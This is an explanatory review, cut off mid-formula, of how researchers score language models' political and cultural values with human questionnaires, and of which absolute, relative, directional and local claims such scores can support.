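# Comparing Language Models' Values and Placing Them on an Absolute Scale: Which Survey-Based Claims Hold Up

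## Survey scores of language models and the kinds of claim made from them

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People consult chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, about politics, religion and morals, so researchers want to know whether the answers lean in some direction. Since about the start of 2023, many researchers have given models questionnaires written for people, scored the answers as they would score a person's, and reported where the score falls. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted twelve studies by February 2024 that had used a single online questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, in this way. All twelve tested some version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

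Researchers use such scores to conclude that a model is left-wing, that it is to the left of another model, or that training moved it leftward. Critics reply that the scores change with the wording, language or answer format. How much this weakens a conclusion depends on what the conclusion claims and how the score was produced.

### From prompt to answer

To survey a model, a researcher sends it a text called a prompt. Röttger and colleagues built their prompts from up to four parts: a request for an opinion, the statement to judge, the permitted answers, and an instruction to pick one. In a typical prompt, the researcher asks for the model's opinion on the proposition that the rich are too highly taxed, lists four numbered options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and tells the model to reply with only the label.

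The researcher can then let the model write a reply and read the chosen option from it. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one reply is weak evidence of what the model tends to answer. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sent each statement separately, four times for each combination of model and language, at a temperature of 0.5. They kept only replies that they could read as a digit from 0 to 3. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, gave ChatGPT the whole questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time.

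Another method uses the model's probabilities instead of a written reply. Before a model produces any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including the answer labels. The researcher takes the probabilities of the labels and rescales them to add up to one. The result shows how much probability the model gives to each answer, such as "agree" or "disagree", rather than only a single choice. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always grant, but it works even on a model that cannot yet follow instructions.

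### One statement through the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements on six topics, from the economy to religion and sex, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

The website does not publish its scoring rule, but Motoki and colleagues published a table of weights and a conversion to the compass scale. Levy Yeyati and colleagues scored their models with the same figures. Each answer is first coded as 0 ("strongly disagree"), 1 ("disagree"), 2 ("agree") or 3 ("strongly agree"). The code is used only to look up a weight, and the weights differ from statement to statement.

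| Statement | Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The freer the market, the freer the people | Economic | −8 | −6 | 0 | 2 |
| All authority should be questioned | Social | 7 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose a model answers "disagree" to the statement about free markets. The code is 1 and the weight is −6, which goes into the economic sum; the statement adds nothing to the social sum. Once all the answers are in, two formulas turn the sums into coordinates:

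economic score = (economic sum ÷ 8) + 0.38

social score = (social sum ÷ 19.5) + 2.41

The "disagree" therefore contributes −6 ÷ 8, or −0.75 of a point. Had the model answered "agree", the contribution would have been zero. Changing "disagree" to "agree" thus adds three quarters of a point, while going from "agree" to "strongly agree" adds only another quarter. In the four runs of GPT-3.5 in English by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the economic weights summed to −48.25 on average, and −48.25 ÷ 8 + 0.38 gives the complete economic score they report, −5.65.

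Eighteen statements count toward the economic axis, 43 count toward the social axis, and one, on whether a genuine free market requires restrictions on monopolies, counts toward neither. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) independently found the same split in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 randomly completed questionnaires to the website, recorded the resulting coordinates, and fitted a linear scoring rule to most of them. On the 50 they held back, the rule's typical error was about 0.003 points, so there is little doubt about how the test turns answers into numbers.

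Because the economic axis has fewer statements, each one affects the coordinate more. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. Debevc and colleagues calculated that purely random answers would scatter about 1.6 times as widely on the economic axis as on the social one.

Every statement gives "agree" a weight of zero, so the two constants in the formulas, 0.38 and 2.41, are the coordinates of a respondent who ticks "agree" for every statement. A respondent who ticks "disagree" for every statement scores −2.41 on the social axis, nearly five points lower. A habit of answering that does not depend on content, which survey researchers call a response style, can therefore look like a political difference.

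### Two instruments with people in them

The Political Compass supplies axes but no population to compare a model with. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which compares models with survey respondents and has no left–right axis. It takes 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, together with the answers that thousands of people gave, and measures how closely a model's answers match those of the US public or of any of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

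Santurkar and colleagues read the model's answer probabilities and set them beside the percentages in the human group. As a measure of difference they chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, that turns one spread of answers into the other. For a question with *N* ordered answers the largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score for one question is

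similarity = 1 − distance ÷ (*N* − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Say that everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that puts all its probability on the next answer, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 0.67; a model that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would call both models equally wrong. Refusals stay out of this sum, and Santurkar and colleagues compare them separately.

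The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map plots each country as a point on two axes, based on people's answers to international surveys of values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed it, and World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) is a recent version. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

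To add language models to the map, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used ten survey questions on matters such as trust in other people, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. They applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which the countries differ most, to the average answers of 88 countries. They kept the two strongest directions, or components, and rescaled them to the published map. The horizontal coordinate is 1.81 times the first component plus 0.38, and the vertical coordinate is 1.61 times the second minus 0.01. They then put each model's answers through the same calculation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.66 toward self-expression and 0.18 toward secular-rational values, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28 and 0.39.

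On both instruments, a reader can compare the model's score with that of a *human anchor*, meaning a person, party or population scored on the same items.

### The stages of training

Some claims are about what training did to a model, which usually happens in stages. Developers first produce a *base model*, which only predicts text. Given a survey question, it may well continue with another survey question. Developers then usually apply *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers of the kind they want. After SFT, the model responds to instructions.

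*Preference optimization* usually follows. People, or another model in their place, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), typically uses a separate reward model trained to predict these judgments. The language model generates answers to prompts, and training reinforces those with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judged pairs themselves, without a reward model. Developers can save a copy of the model after each stage, and anyone with the copies can give them all the same questionnaire.

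### What moves a score besides the model

A model's survey scores depend partly on the wording of the prompt. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone, one model moved 2.4 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to that between countries. Paraphrasing alone also shifts Political Compass scores. The language of the prompt matters too, most of all for GPT-3.5, whose economic score Levy Yeyati and colleagues put at −5.65 in English and −0.87 in French. Option order affects scores because some models favour whichever answer comes first, which is one reason Debevc and colleagues varied the order, along with seven other features of the test, across 300 sampled configurations. Ten of the twelve studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used a forced choice, which tells the model to pick one of the options and say nothing else. This makes the model take a side that it might not otherwise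 take. The instruction is meant to prevent refusals, which can make measurement impossible. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt that Nguyen and Ahmad tried, so it has no position on their map.

Language models often don't choose an answer unless the prompt requires one. When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose an option, the most compliant of their ten models gave a usable answer to 76 percent of the Political Compass statements, and four models gave no usable answers. In most of the unusable replies, the model didn't refuse outright. It typically disclaimed any personal opinion and then set out arguments on both sides, which is not one of the test's answer options.

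### Four kinds of claim

An *absolute claim*, such as "GPT-4o is left-libertarian", states that a model holds a given position, ideology or value profile. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) formally defines a model's "absolute bias" as its distance from the centre of the left–right scale. This definition is clear, but it assumes that the centre stands for something, and the zero of the Political Compass is not the average opinion of any known public.

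A *relative claim* is about the order of two or more models measured in the same way, or the distance between them. An example is "On the English questionnaire, GPT-5.2 is more libertarian than GPT-4o", for which Levy Yeyati and colleagues report scores of −6.09 and −5.28 respectively. The term covers comparisons that researchers make between models, not those they ask a model to make, such as between two politicians. A relative claim doesn't need a centre as long as it uses terms like "further left". *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) has a comparative title, but "less biased" ranks the two models by their distance from neutrality, so the ranking depends on where the centre is placed. Moving the centre far enough would make the less biased model the more biased one, even if neither model's answers changed.

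A *directional claim* states that one model moved a certain way between two stages of training, as in "Human feedback moved the model toward the opinions of liberals." The results of Santurkar and colleagues suggest a shift of this kind. OpenAI's base model davinci matched the answers of liberal and conservative Americans about equally well, with similarities of 0.774 and 0.773. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, the figures were 0.721 and 0.683. The tuned model resembled both groups less, and its similarity to conservatives fell more. However, this compares two products rather than two saved stages of one training run. Santurkar and colleagues also group supervised and reinforcement methods together under "human feedback", so their figures don't separate the effects of the two. They warn that some of the models they class as base models may already have had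 instruction training, since the vendors' descriptions were incomplete. Successive generations, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, are also different models, so a statement about the gap between them is a relative claim even when it is phrased as a movement.

A *local claim* applies only to the setting of the test, as in "Asked in French, with the official translation and four permitted answers, GPT-3.5 scored −0.87 on the economic axis." The term comes from Röttger and colleagues, who recommend local claims over global ones and tests that resemble actual use. Any of the other three kinds of claim can also be local, because the term describes only a claim's scope. The comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o above is already partly local, because it names the English questionnaire. Without those words, it would be a claim about the two models in every language, which an English score only weakly supports.

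### How much an absolute claim asserts

Absolute claims vary in how specific they are. The least specific is that a model falls on one side of one axis. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models in English, Spanish and French, and all fifteen results fell on the economic left. For a model that scores near −5.7, such a claim would be wrong only if the score were off by more than five points.

A model's scores on both the economic and social axes determine its quadrant. Researchers at TU Dortmund found that ChatGPT scored in the left-libertarian quadrant every time they ran the Political Compass Test. In the three-language study, fourteen of the fifteen results fell there. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, which scored 0.31 on the social axis, slightly on the authoritarian side.

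Claims about which party a model is closest to need an anchor, such as the answers of that party's supporters, more than they need a centre. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT leans toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. They based this on answers to the 62 statements rather than on compass coordinates. They had ChatGPT answer the statements 100 times without a role, 100 times as an average Democrat and 100 times as an average Republican, then averaged the answers to each statement and correlated the averages. The answers without a role had a correlation of 0.96 with the Democratic role and −0.12 with the Republican one. However, the anchor was ChatGPT's own imitation of a Democrat, not the answers of actual Democrats. If the imitation is poor, the default answers may be close to a caricature and some distance from the party. OpinionQA avoids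 this problem because its Democrats are survey respondents.

An exact coordinate is the strongest kind of claim made from survey scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give coordinates to three decimals, but they also report how much the scores varied over four runs. For GPT-3.5 in French, the standard deviation on the economic axis works out at almost 0.9 of a point, even with the prompt, language and questionnaire held fixed, so even the first decimal is doubtful for that model. Debevc and colleagues report an average over 300 configurations, with its uncertainty. This average is steadier than a single reading, but it describes the model under a particular mixture of prompts, and a researcher who chose a different mixture could get a different number.

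## The case for placing a model on a human political or cultural scale

Defenders of absolute claims argue that many models, tested on many questionnaires over several years, have generally scored left of centre on economics and liberal on social questions. A quirk of one test might push one model leftward, but unrelated quirks seem less likely to push so many models the same way. Newer studies also score models on questions that voters, legislators and parties have answered, so "left" means left of particular people or parties.

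Defenders also argue that a model can have a measurable ideology without having convictions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses "ideology" to mean a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions. Political scientists already measure legislators' ideology this way, using recorded votes, without access to their private beliefs. On this definition, a model that keeps giving left-wing answers is left-wing.

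### The early placements

Researchers first placed ChatGPT on a political scale in early 2023. In *The Political Ideology of Conversational AI* (2023), Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". They used the Political Compass and voting-advice questionnaires, which tell voters which party is closest to their views. The questionnaires let them compare ChatGPT with German and Dutch parties. Motoki and colleagues reached a similar result the same year by comparing ChatGPT's default answers with those it gave when imitating partisans. David Rozado first tested ChatGPT alone and then, in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), gave 24 models a set of political orientation tests. On one of them, the American edition of the iSideWith quiz, the models tended to agree more with Democrats than with Republicans.

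Later work extended the pattern. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) scored popular models with the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting-advice questionnaire. They found that the models agreed more with left-leaning parties, and that this tendency was strongest in larger models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that models stayed in the same region in all three languages they tried, and studies using the cultural map have repeatedly placed models near Western countries.

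These early studies used weak instruments. Aldahoul and colleagues object that iSideWith is a commercial quiz with an opaque scoring method and no evidence that it measures what it is supposed to. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that Hartmann, Motoki and Rozado all limited the models to fixed answers. The early results agree with one another, but this may be partly because the studies share that method.

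### Models beside voters, legislators and judges

Aldahoul and colleagues tested 43 models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen. They used voters, members of the House of Representatives and Supreme Court justices as human reference points. For each, they told the model to play that role and pick one of the permitted answers.

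| Human anchor | Items | Where the models fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 American voters | 46 policy questions from a 2022 election survey | All on the Democratic side |
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | Mostly between the parties on the main axis, liberal on a second axis of civil rights |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases, 2006–2026 | All to the left of the moderate conservatives Roberts and Kennedy |

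The voter comparison is the easiest to interpret. The questions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey, and covered abortion, climate, guns, healthcare, immigration, policing and public spending. Each model had to answer with a single word, such as "support" or "oppose". Aldahoul and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the answers to a single scale, which accounts for 32 percent of their variation. Strong Democrats average about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero, and some, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Even the most conservative models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, were to the left of the average woman in the survey and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

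The other two anchors give weaker support. Aldahoul and colleagues placed models among legislators using W-NOMINATE, a method that puts those who vote alike close together. But the text of a bill or court case often doesn't reveal which side is conservative, and the models' votes scattered. On court cases, the models matched each party's usual vote almost equally often. A model that was guessing could also end up between the parties, so a moderate score may not reflect moderate positions.

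W-NOMINATE puts Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, at the liberal end of the models. But on a simpler count of how often each model voted with each party in the 2023–2024 Congress, it is among the most Republican-leaning. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options on bills from that Congress, its answers agreed with one another no better than chance. Its place on the legislators' scale is therefore weak evidence of its politics.

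### How far the answers survive rewording

Critics of survey scores would expect the voter result to depend on the instruction to "pretend you are a U.S. voter". Aldahoul and colleagues therefore repeated the survey with five other instructions. Three kept the voter but changed the wording, one dropped the role, and one asked the model to answer "as an LLM". They compared each new set of answers with the original using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for matches that would occur by chance:

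kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average kappa was 0.77 for the three rewordings, 0.72 without the role and 0.62 for "as an LLM".

Suppose that under each instruction a model supports half of the policies and opposes the rest. Two unrelated sets of such answers would agree on about half the items, so a kappa of 0.7 corresponds to agreement on 85 percent. The researchers added the 2024 survey for this check, which compared 92 answers. About 14 of those answers would change at a kappa of 0.7, and about 17 at 0.62.

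That is a fair amount of change for a few altered words, though not enough to suggest that the answers are arbitrary. The effect on the overall score depends on the direction of the changes, which kappa doesn't record. Fourteen changes split evenly between left and right would largely cancel out, while fourteen in the same direction would shift the score noticeably. Kappa is therefore direct evidence that most answers are stable, but only indirect evidence that the model's position on the scale is stable.

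The averages also leave out ten models, several of them Google's, that took a position on fewer than half the items under at least one instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave usable answers to the same question under both the original instruction and an altered one. With nearly all the models included, the "as an LLM" average falls to 0.53, because the researchers count a switch to refusal as a changed answer. Defenders can reasonably reply that a refusal isn't a move to the right, but a model that refuses whenever the instruction changes has a survey position only under the original instruction.

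### Votes in three parliaments

American voters are a narrow standard for models that people use worldwide. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected parliamentary motions and the votes that parties cast on them: 15 Dutch parties on 2,701 motions, 9 Norwegian parties on 10,584 and 10 Spanish parties on 2,480. They removed each motion's preamble, which often contains persuasive language, and told the models to vote for or against the rest. On Spanish motions the models could also abstain, as parties in Spain can.

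They tested eight general models in every country: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek 7B. They added NorskGPT for Norway and Águila 7B for Spain. Most are small by current standards, and none is a recent frontier model.

To place the language models among the parties, Chen and colleagues used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on two axes. One axis is economic left to right, and the other, GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The researchers fitted a partial least squares regression that predicts a party's expert ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. When they tested the method by leaving out one party at a time, it accounted for between 81 and 97 percent of the variation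 in the expert ratings.

In Norway, the language models landed near the Labour Party and other progressive parties. In Spain, they fell between the moderate left and the centre, closest to the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan nationalist parties. In the Netherlands, they scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, which Chen and colleagues describe as centre-left, although that range straddles the midpoint. On the cultural axis, they scored about 5 to 6 and the Dutch progressive parties about 1 to 2, so the models were closer to the Christian Democrats.

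A direct count of matching votes looks more one-sided. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing and far-right parties, such as the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox. On the same Dutch votes, the models therefore look close to the Socialist Party by this count but culturally moderate by the other measure. The firmest conclusion from the two measures is that the models' positions are distant from those of the far right.

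A habit of voting "for" could contribute to this pattern. A model that supported every motion would agree with each party exactly as often as that party voted in favour. If left-wing parties supported more motions than right-wing parties did, the model would look left-wing even though it had not distinguished between motions. A fictitious voter who supports every motion would be a useful baseline for the agreement figures.

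Chen and colleagues did run a test whose results such a habit can't easily explain. They attributed each motion to every party in turn, without changing its text, and measured how much the model's support rose or fell compared with the unattributed motion. Most models supported motions less when the named party was on the right, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. The text and the two permitted answers stayed the same, so the difference has to come from the party's name. Some models reacted less selectively. Naming the party raised Llama 2 7B's support for most parties' motions and lowered Mistral 7B's support for those of nearly every Norwegian party.

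The researchers also varied the instruction in the Dutch and Norwegian tests by adding detail, reversing the order of the two answers, or replacing "for" and "against" with pairs such as "agree" and "disagree". Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Llama 2 7B changed their votes most often, while the two GPT models rarely did. The models' placements and their pattern of agreement with parties barely changed. This result is evidence about the models' positions, whereas the kappa figures cover only their individual answers.

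### A smaller lean on a better questionnaire

Even if a test correctly identifies the direction of a model's political leaning, it may misjudge the size. Faulborn and colleagues compared the Political Compass with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have developed and documented over decades. The Political Compass has little such documentation, and some of its statements are loaded or, like the one about astrology, not obviously political. The researchers gave 11 models 89 statements from the two sources, each in three versions and with ten introductions. They collected three answers to each combination, for a total of 88,110. Nine of the ten introductions let the model answer freely, and a trained classifier sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement, neutrality and irrelevance.

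One of the three versions reversed the political meaning of the statement. This matters because of how the score works. For left-wing statements, the researchers subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, and they do the same for right-wing statements. The lean is then

lean = (right-wing result − left-wing result) ÷ 2

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would get 1 on both sides and a lean of 0. The Political Compass has no such safeguard.

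The lean shrank for some models but didn't disappear. No model was clearly on the right on either questionnaire, and the models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left. The Political Compass exaggerated the overall lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of Llama 2 13B and both Mistral models. The choice of questionnaire made little difference for GPT-4 and Falcon 40B Instruct, and GPT-4 was close to the centre on both. The most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the corner of the map.

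GPT-3.5's answers on welfare show how wording can produce such a gap. It agreed with a right-wing statement on the Political Compass, that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support. It also agreed with a left-wing statement in the World Values Survey, that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Many people hold both opinions, but a test with only one of these items would miss the other opinion.

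The two questionnaires also ranked the models somewhat differently. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.6 on the cultural one. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means that the questionnaires ordered about 11 pairs differently. Faulborn and colleagues conclude that their results don't discredit the earlier studies, which seems right about the direction of the models' lean. But the Political Compass overstated the lean of GPT-3.5, which all twelve studies in Röttger and colleagues' review had tested.

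The instruments also give different results on model size. Exler and colleagues found the strongest left-wing lean in the larger models, while Faulborn and colleagues found little difference between the smaller and larger instruction-trained models in the Llama and Falcon families. The claim that larger models are more left-wing therefore has much less support than the claim that these models lean left.

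### Whether the instruments are independent

Agreement between instruments is evidence for a placement only if the instruments could have given different results. If ten questionnaires all present a short statement and offer only a few answers, they may all trigger the same response habit, and the tenth result adds little to the first. The election survey and the parliamentary test have far better items than the Political Compass, but they also require a choice between fixed answers.

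Defenders can point out that researchers have varied the format considerably. Faulborn and colleagues reversed their statements and allowed free answers, and Debevc and colleagues still found a lean after averaging 300 configurations of the Political Compass. As a control in their 43-model study, Aldahoul and colleagues also gave the election survey to the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These mostly scored near the middle, while the instruction-trained versions scored close to strong Democrats, so the fixed-answer format alone doesn't push every model to the left. But the format may still affect trained models in particular, and a base model can score near the middle by answering haphazardly. Qwen's base version gave the conservative answer 46 percent of the time, close to a coin toss.

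Ordinary conversation is a better test because it has no answer options. Aldahoul and colleagues sent five other models the users' questions from 883 political conversations between American users and ChatGPT. Three language models then judged whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral. In all six sets of replies, the liberal share was larger than the conservative share. The gap was 6.3 percentage points for the original ChatGPT replies and ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3 among the others.

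The lean also appears outside questionnaires, in the same direction but much less often. Depending on the model, 64 to 81 percent of replies in these conversations were neutral, so the impression that a model talks like a strong Democrat doesn't hold up. The judges agreed only modestly with one another, with an average kappa of 0.38, and all three came from companies whose models they were judging.

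### Roles and default positions

Another objection is that a model's position can shift a lot when the user gives it a character to play. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight (downloadable) models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people. Even when the descriptions had no explicit political label, the smallest models' answers covered 14 to 35 percent of the compass, and those of the largest covered as much as 49 percent. When the researchers added a right-wing authoritarian label, all seven models moved in that direction.

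Defenders reply that an actor who can play a conservative may still be a liberal, and that the position a model takes without an assigned role is the one that matters. This reply holds as long as the model has such a default position and the researcher measured it. In the 43-model study, removing the voter role changed relatively few answers for the models that kept answering, which suggests that many of them have a default. Aldahoul and colleagues still call their placements "role-conditioned". In their view, a model has a family of response patterns that depend on its role and instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology. Their evidence better supports claims about how a model answers as an American voter than claims about how it answers in every setting.

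### Averages that hide opposite positions

A single score can also conceal strong positions that offset one another. Aldahoul and colleagues scored the models separately on each issue, with 0 for the average strong Democrat and 1 for the average strong Republican. These are the results for three of the models and for the median voter:

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
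|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.50 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.70 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.37 |
| Policing | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o is at or to the left of strong Democrats on every issue, so "left-wing" describes it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to describe. Its eight scores average 0.34, close to the median voter's 0.30, but it is to the right of strong Republicans on guns and to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and spending. Each issue score comes from only a handful of questions, so one changed answer can move it a long way. The small number of questions may also explain why 32 of the 39 models in the full set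 have exactly the same healthcare score.

The study also reports an overall measure of inconsistency, but it is less informative than the table. The researchers coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1 and calculated the variance, which equals 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of conservative answers. The models averaged 0.60, almost the same as the 0.61 for strong partisans. For a model on the liberal side, 0.60 corresponds to about 18 percent conservative answers. A model whose conservative answers were all about policing would get the same result as one whose conservative answers were spread across every issue.

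Defenders can accept all this and keep a version of their claim. Most human voters also hold mixed opinions (the median voter's variance is 0.79), and political scientists still place them on a left–right scale. The models' strong positions also don't cancel out across the group. About half of the issue scores are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 percent are to the right of the average strong Republican. This is good evidence that these models generally tilt left on American policy questions. For an individual model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores by issue are a much better guide than the overall position.

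## The case for comparing models instead of placing them

Researchers can test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is to the right of GPT-4o by asking both models the same questions under the same conditions, without defining a political centre. Supporters of relative claims argue that much of the distortion in survey scores affects every model equally, so subtracting one score from another removes it. The argument comes from educational testing theory, and a few lines of algebra show its limits.

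### What subtraction removes

Suppose researchers give several models a questionnaire under several prompts. Each score then has four parts:

score = position + shared error + model-specific error + noise

The position is what the researcher wants to know, meaning the model's average score over all the prompts that would have been reasonable to use. The *shared error* is the amount by which a particular prompt moves every model. The *model-specific error* is the further amount by which that prompt moves this model, and noise is the random variation from one run to the next. Subtracting model B's score from model A's under the same prompt gives

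A − B = difference in position + difference in model-specific error + difference in noise

Comparing two models removes only the error they share. Suppose two imaginary models have positions of −4 and −2, and a French translation raises every score by 3. They now score −1 and +1. Both scores are wrong, and the second is on the wrong side of zero, but the gap is still 2. If the translation instead raises the first model's score by 3 and the second's by only 0.5, they score −1 and −1.5, and their order is reversed. Running the French version a hundred times would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct the reversal.

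There is also a gain in precision. Any questionnaire is a selection from the questions that its designers might have asked, so a score would have come out somewhat differently with another selection. The uncertainty of a difference depends on whether the two scores would have changed together:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when questions that raise one model's score also raise the other's. Suppose each score has a variance of 1. If the models answered unrelated sets of questions, the covariance is zero and the difference has a variance of 2, so it is less certain than either score. If they answered the same questions and their answers have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference falls to 2 − 1.6, or 0.4, so the researcher knows the gap between the models more precisely than the position of either one.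 With equal variances, this happens whenever the correlation is above 0.5.

Two models' error bars can therefore overlap even when the difference between the models is well established. The right check is to calculate the difference between their scores on each question. The advantage of comparing models disappears when GPT-4o's score comes from one paper and Claude's from another that used different questions.

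### Two reliabilities from one set of scores

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, treats a test result as a sample from the results that other questions, prompts or raters would have produced. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts it to language models and splits the error into terms for items, prompts, models and the interactions between them. The theory has one reliability coefficient for rankings and another for absolute levels. For models tested under *n* prompts, they are

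ranking reliability = M ÷ (M + I ÷ *n*)

absolute reliability = M ÷ (M + P ÷ *n* + I ÷ *n*)

M is the variance of the models' positions, P is the variance across prompts of the error that all models share, and I is the variance of the model-specific error (the model-by-prompt interaction). When each model answers each prompt only once, I also includes the noise. Both coefficients run from 0 to 1. They differ only in whether they include P, because shared error affects the models' levels but not their order.

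Here are two invented cases with five prompts each. The second swaps the two error variances of the first.

| | Mostly shared error | Mostly model-specific error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models (M) | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt variance (P) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Model-by-prompt variance (I) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ranking reliability | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Absolute reliability | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Prompts needed for a ranking reliability of 0.8 | 2 | 16 |
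| Prompts needed for an absolute reliability of 0.8 | 18 | 18 |

In the first case, ranking reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 ÷ 5), or 0.91, and absolute reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ 5 + 0.5 ÷ 5), or 0.53. In the second, ranking reliability drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ 5), or 0.56, but absolute reliability stays at 0.53 because it depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, which is the same in both cases.

Testing a single model can't distinguish the two cases, because its score varies between prompts with a variance of 4.5 in both. If GPT-3.5 moves several points when the wording changes, that is therefore strong evidence against quoting its coordinate, but almost no evidence about whether it is to the left of GPT-4. Finding that out requires testing both models with the same changes. Relative claims can hold up even if total sensitivity to prompts is enormous, as long as model-specific error is small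 compared with the real differences between the models.

The coefficients depend on both the test and the set of models. Adding one extreme model increases M and so raises the ranking reliability, even though the original models are no easier to tell apart from one another.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, calculated both coefficients on real scores, but with language models as the raters instead of the things being rated. Seven models, from seven developers, rated 1,946 earnings calls by large American companies on thirteen measures such as sentiment and uncertainty. For the average of the seven ratings, ranking reliability was 0.84 and absolute reliability was 0.72, averaged over the thirteen measures. Ranking reliability can never be lower than absolute reliability, because its formula has one fewer error term, so the informative result is how much the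 gap varied between measures. On uncertainty, the models ranked the calls fairly consistently (0.90) but disagreed about the level (0.65). On sentiment, the two figures were 0.97 and 0.95.

The same data give a reason not to assume that most error is shared. Stable differences between the raters, which cancel when calls are ranked, made up 33.4 percent of the variation in scores, while disagreements about particular calls, which don't cancel, made up 32.2 percent.

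### When two models take the same test

Survey researchers ran into this condition long before language models existed. When they compare the average trust or religiosity of two countries, they first check that the questionnaire works in the same way in both, a condition called measurement invariance. In its simplest form, each respondent's expected score is

score = *a* + *b* × position

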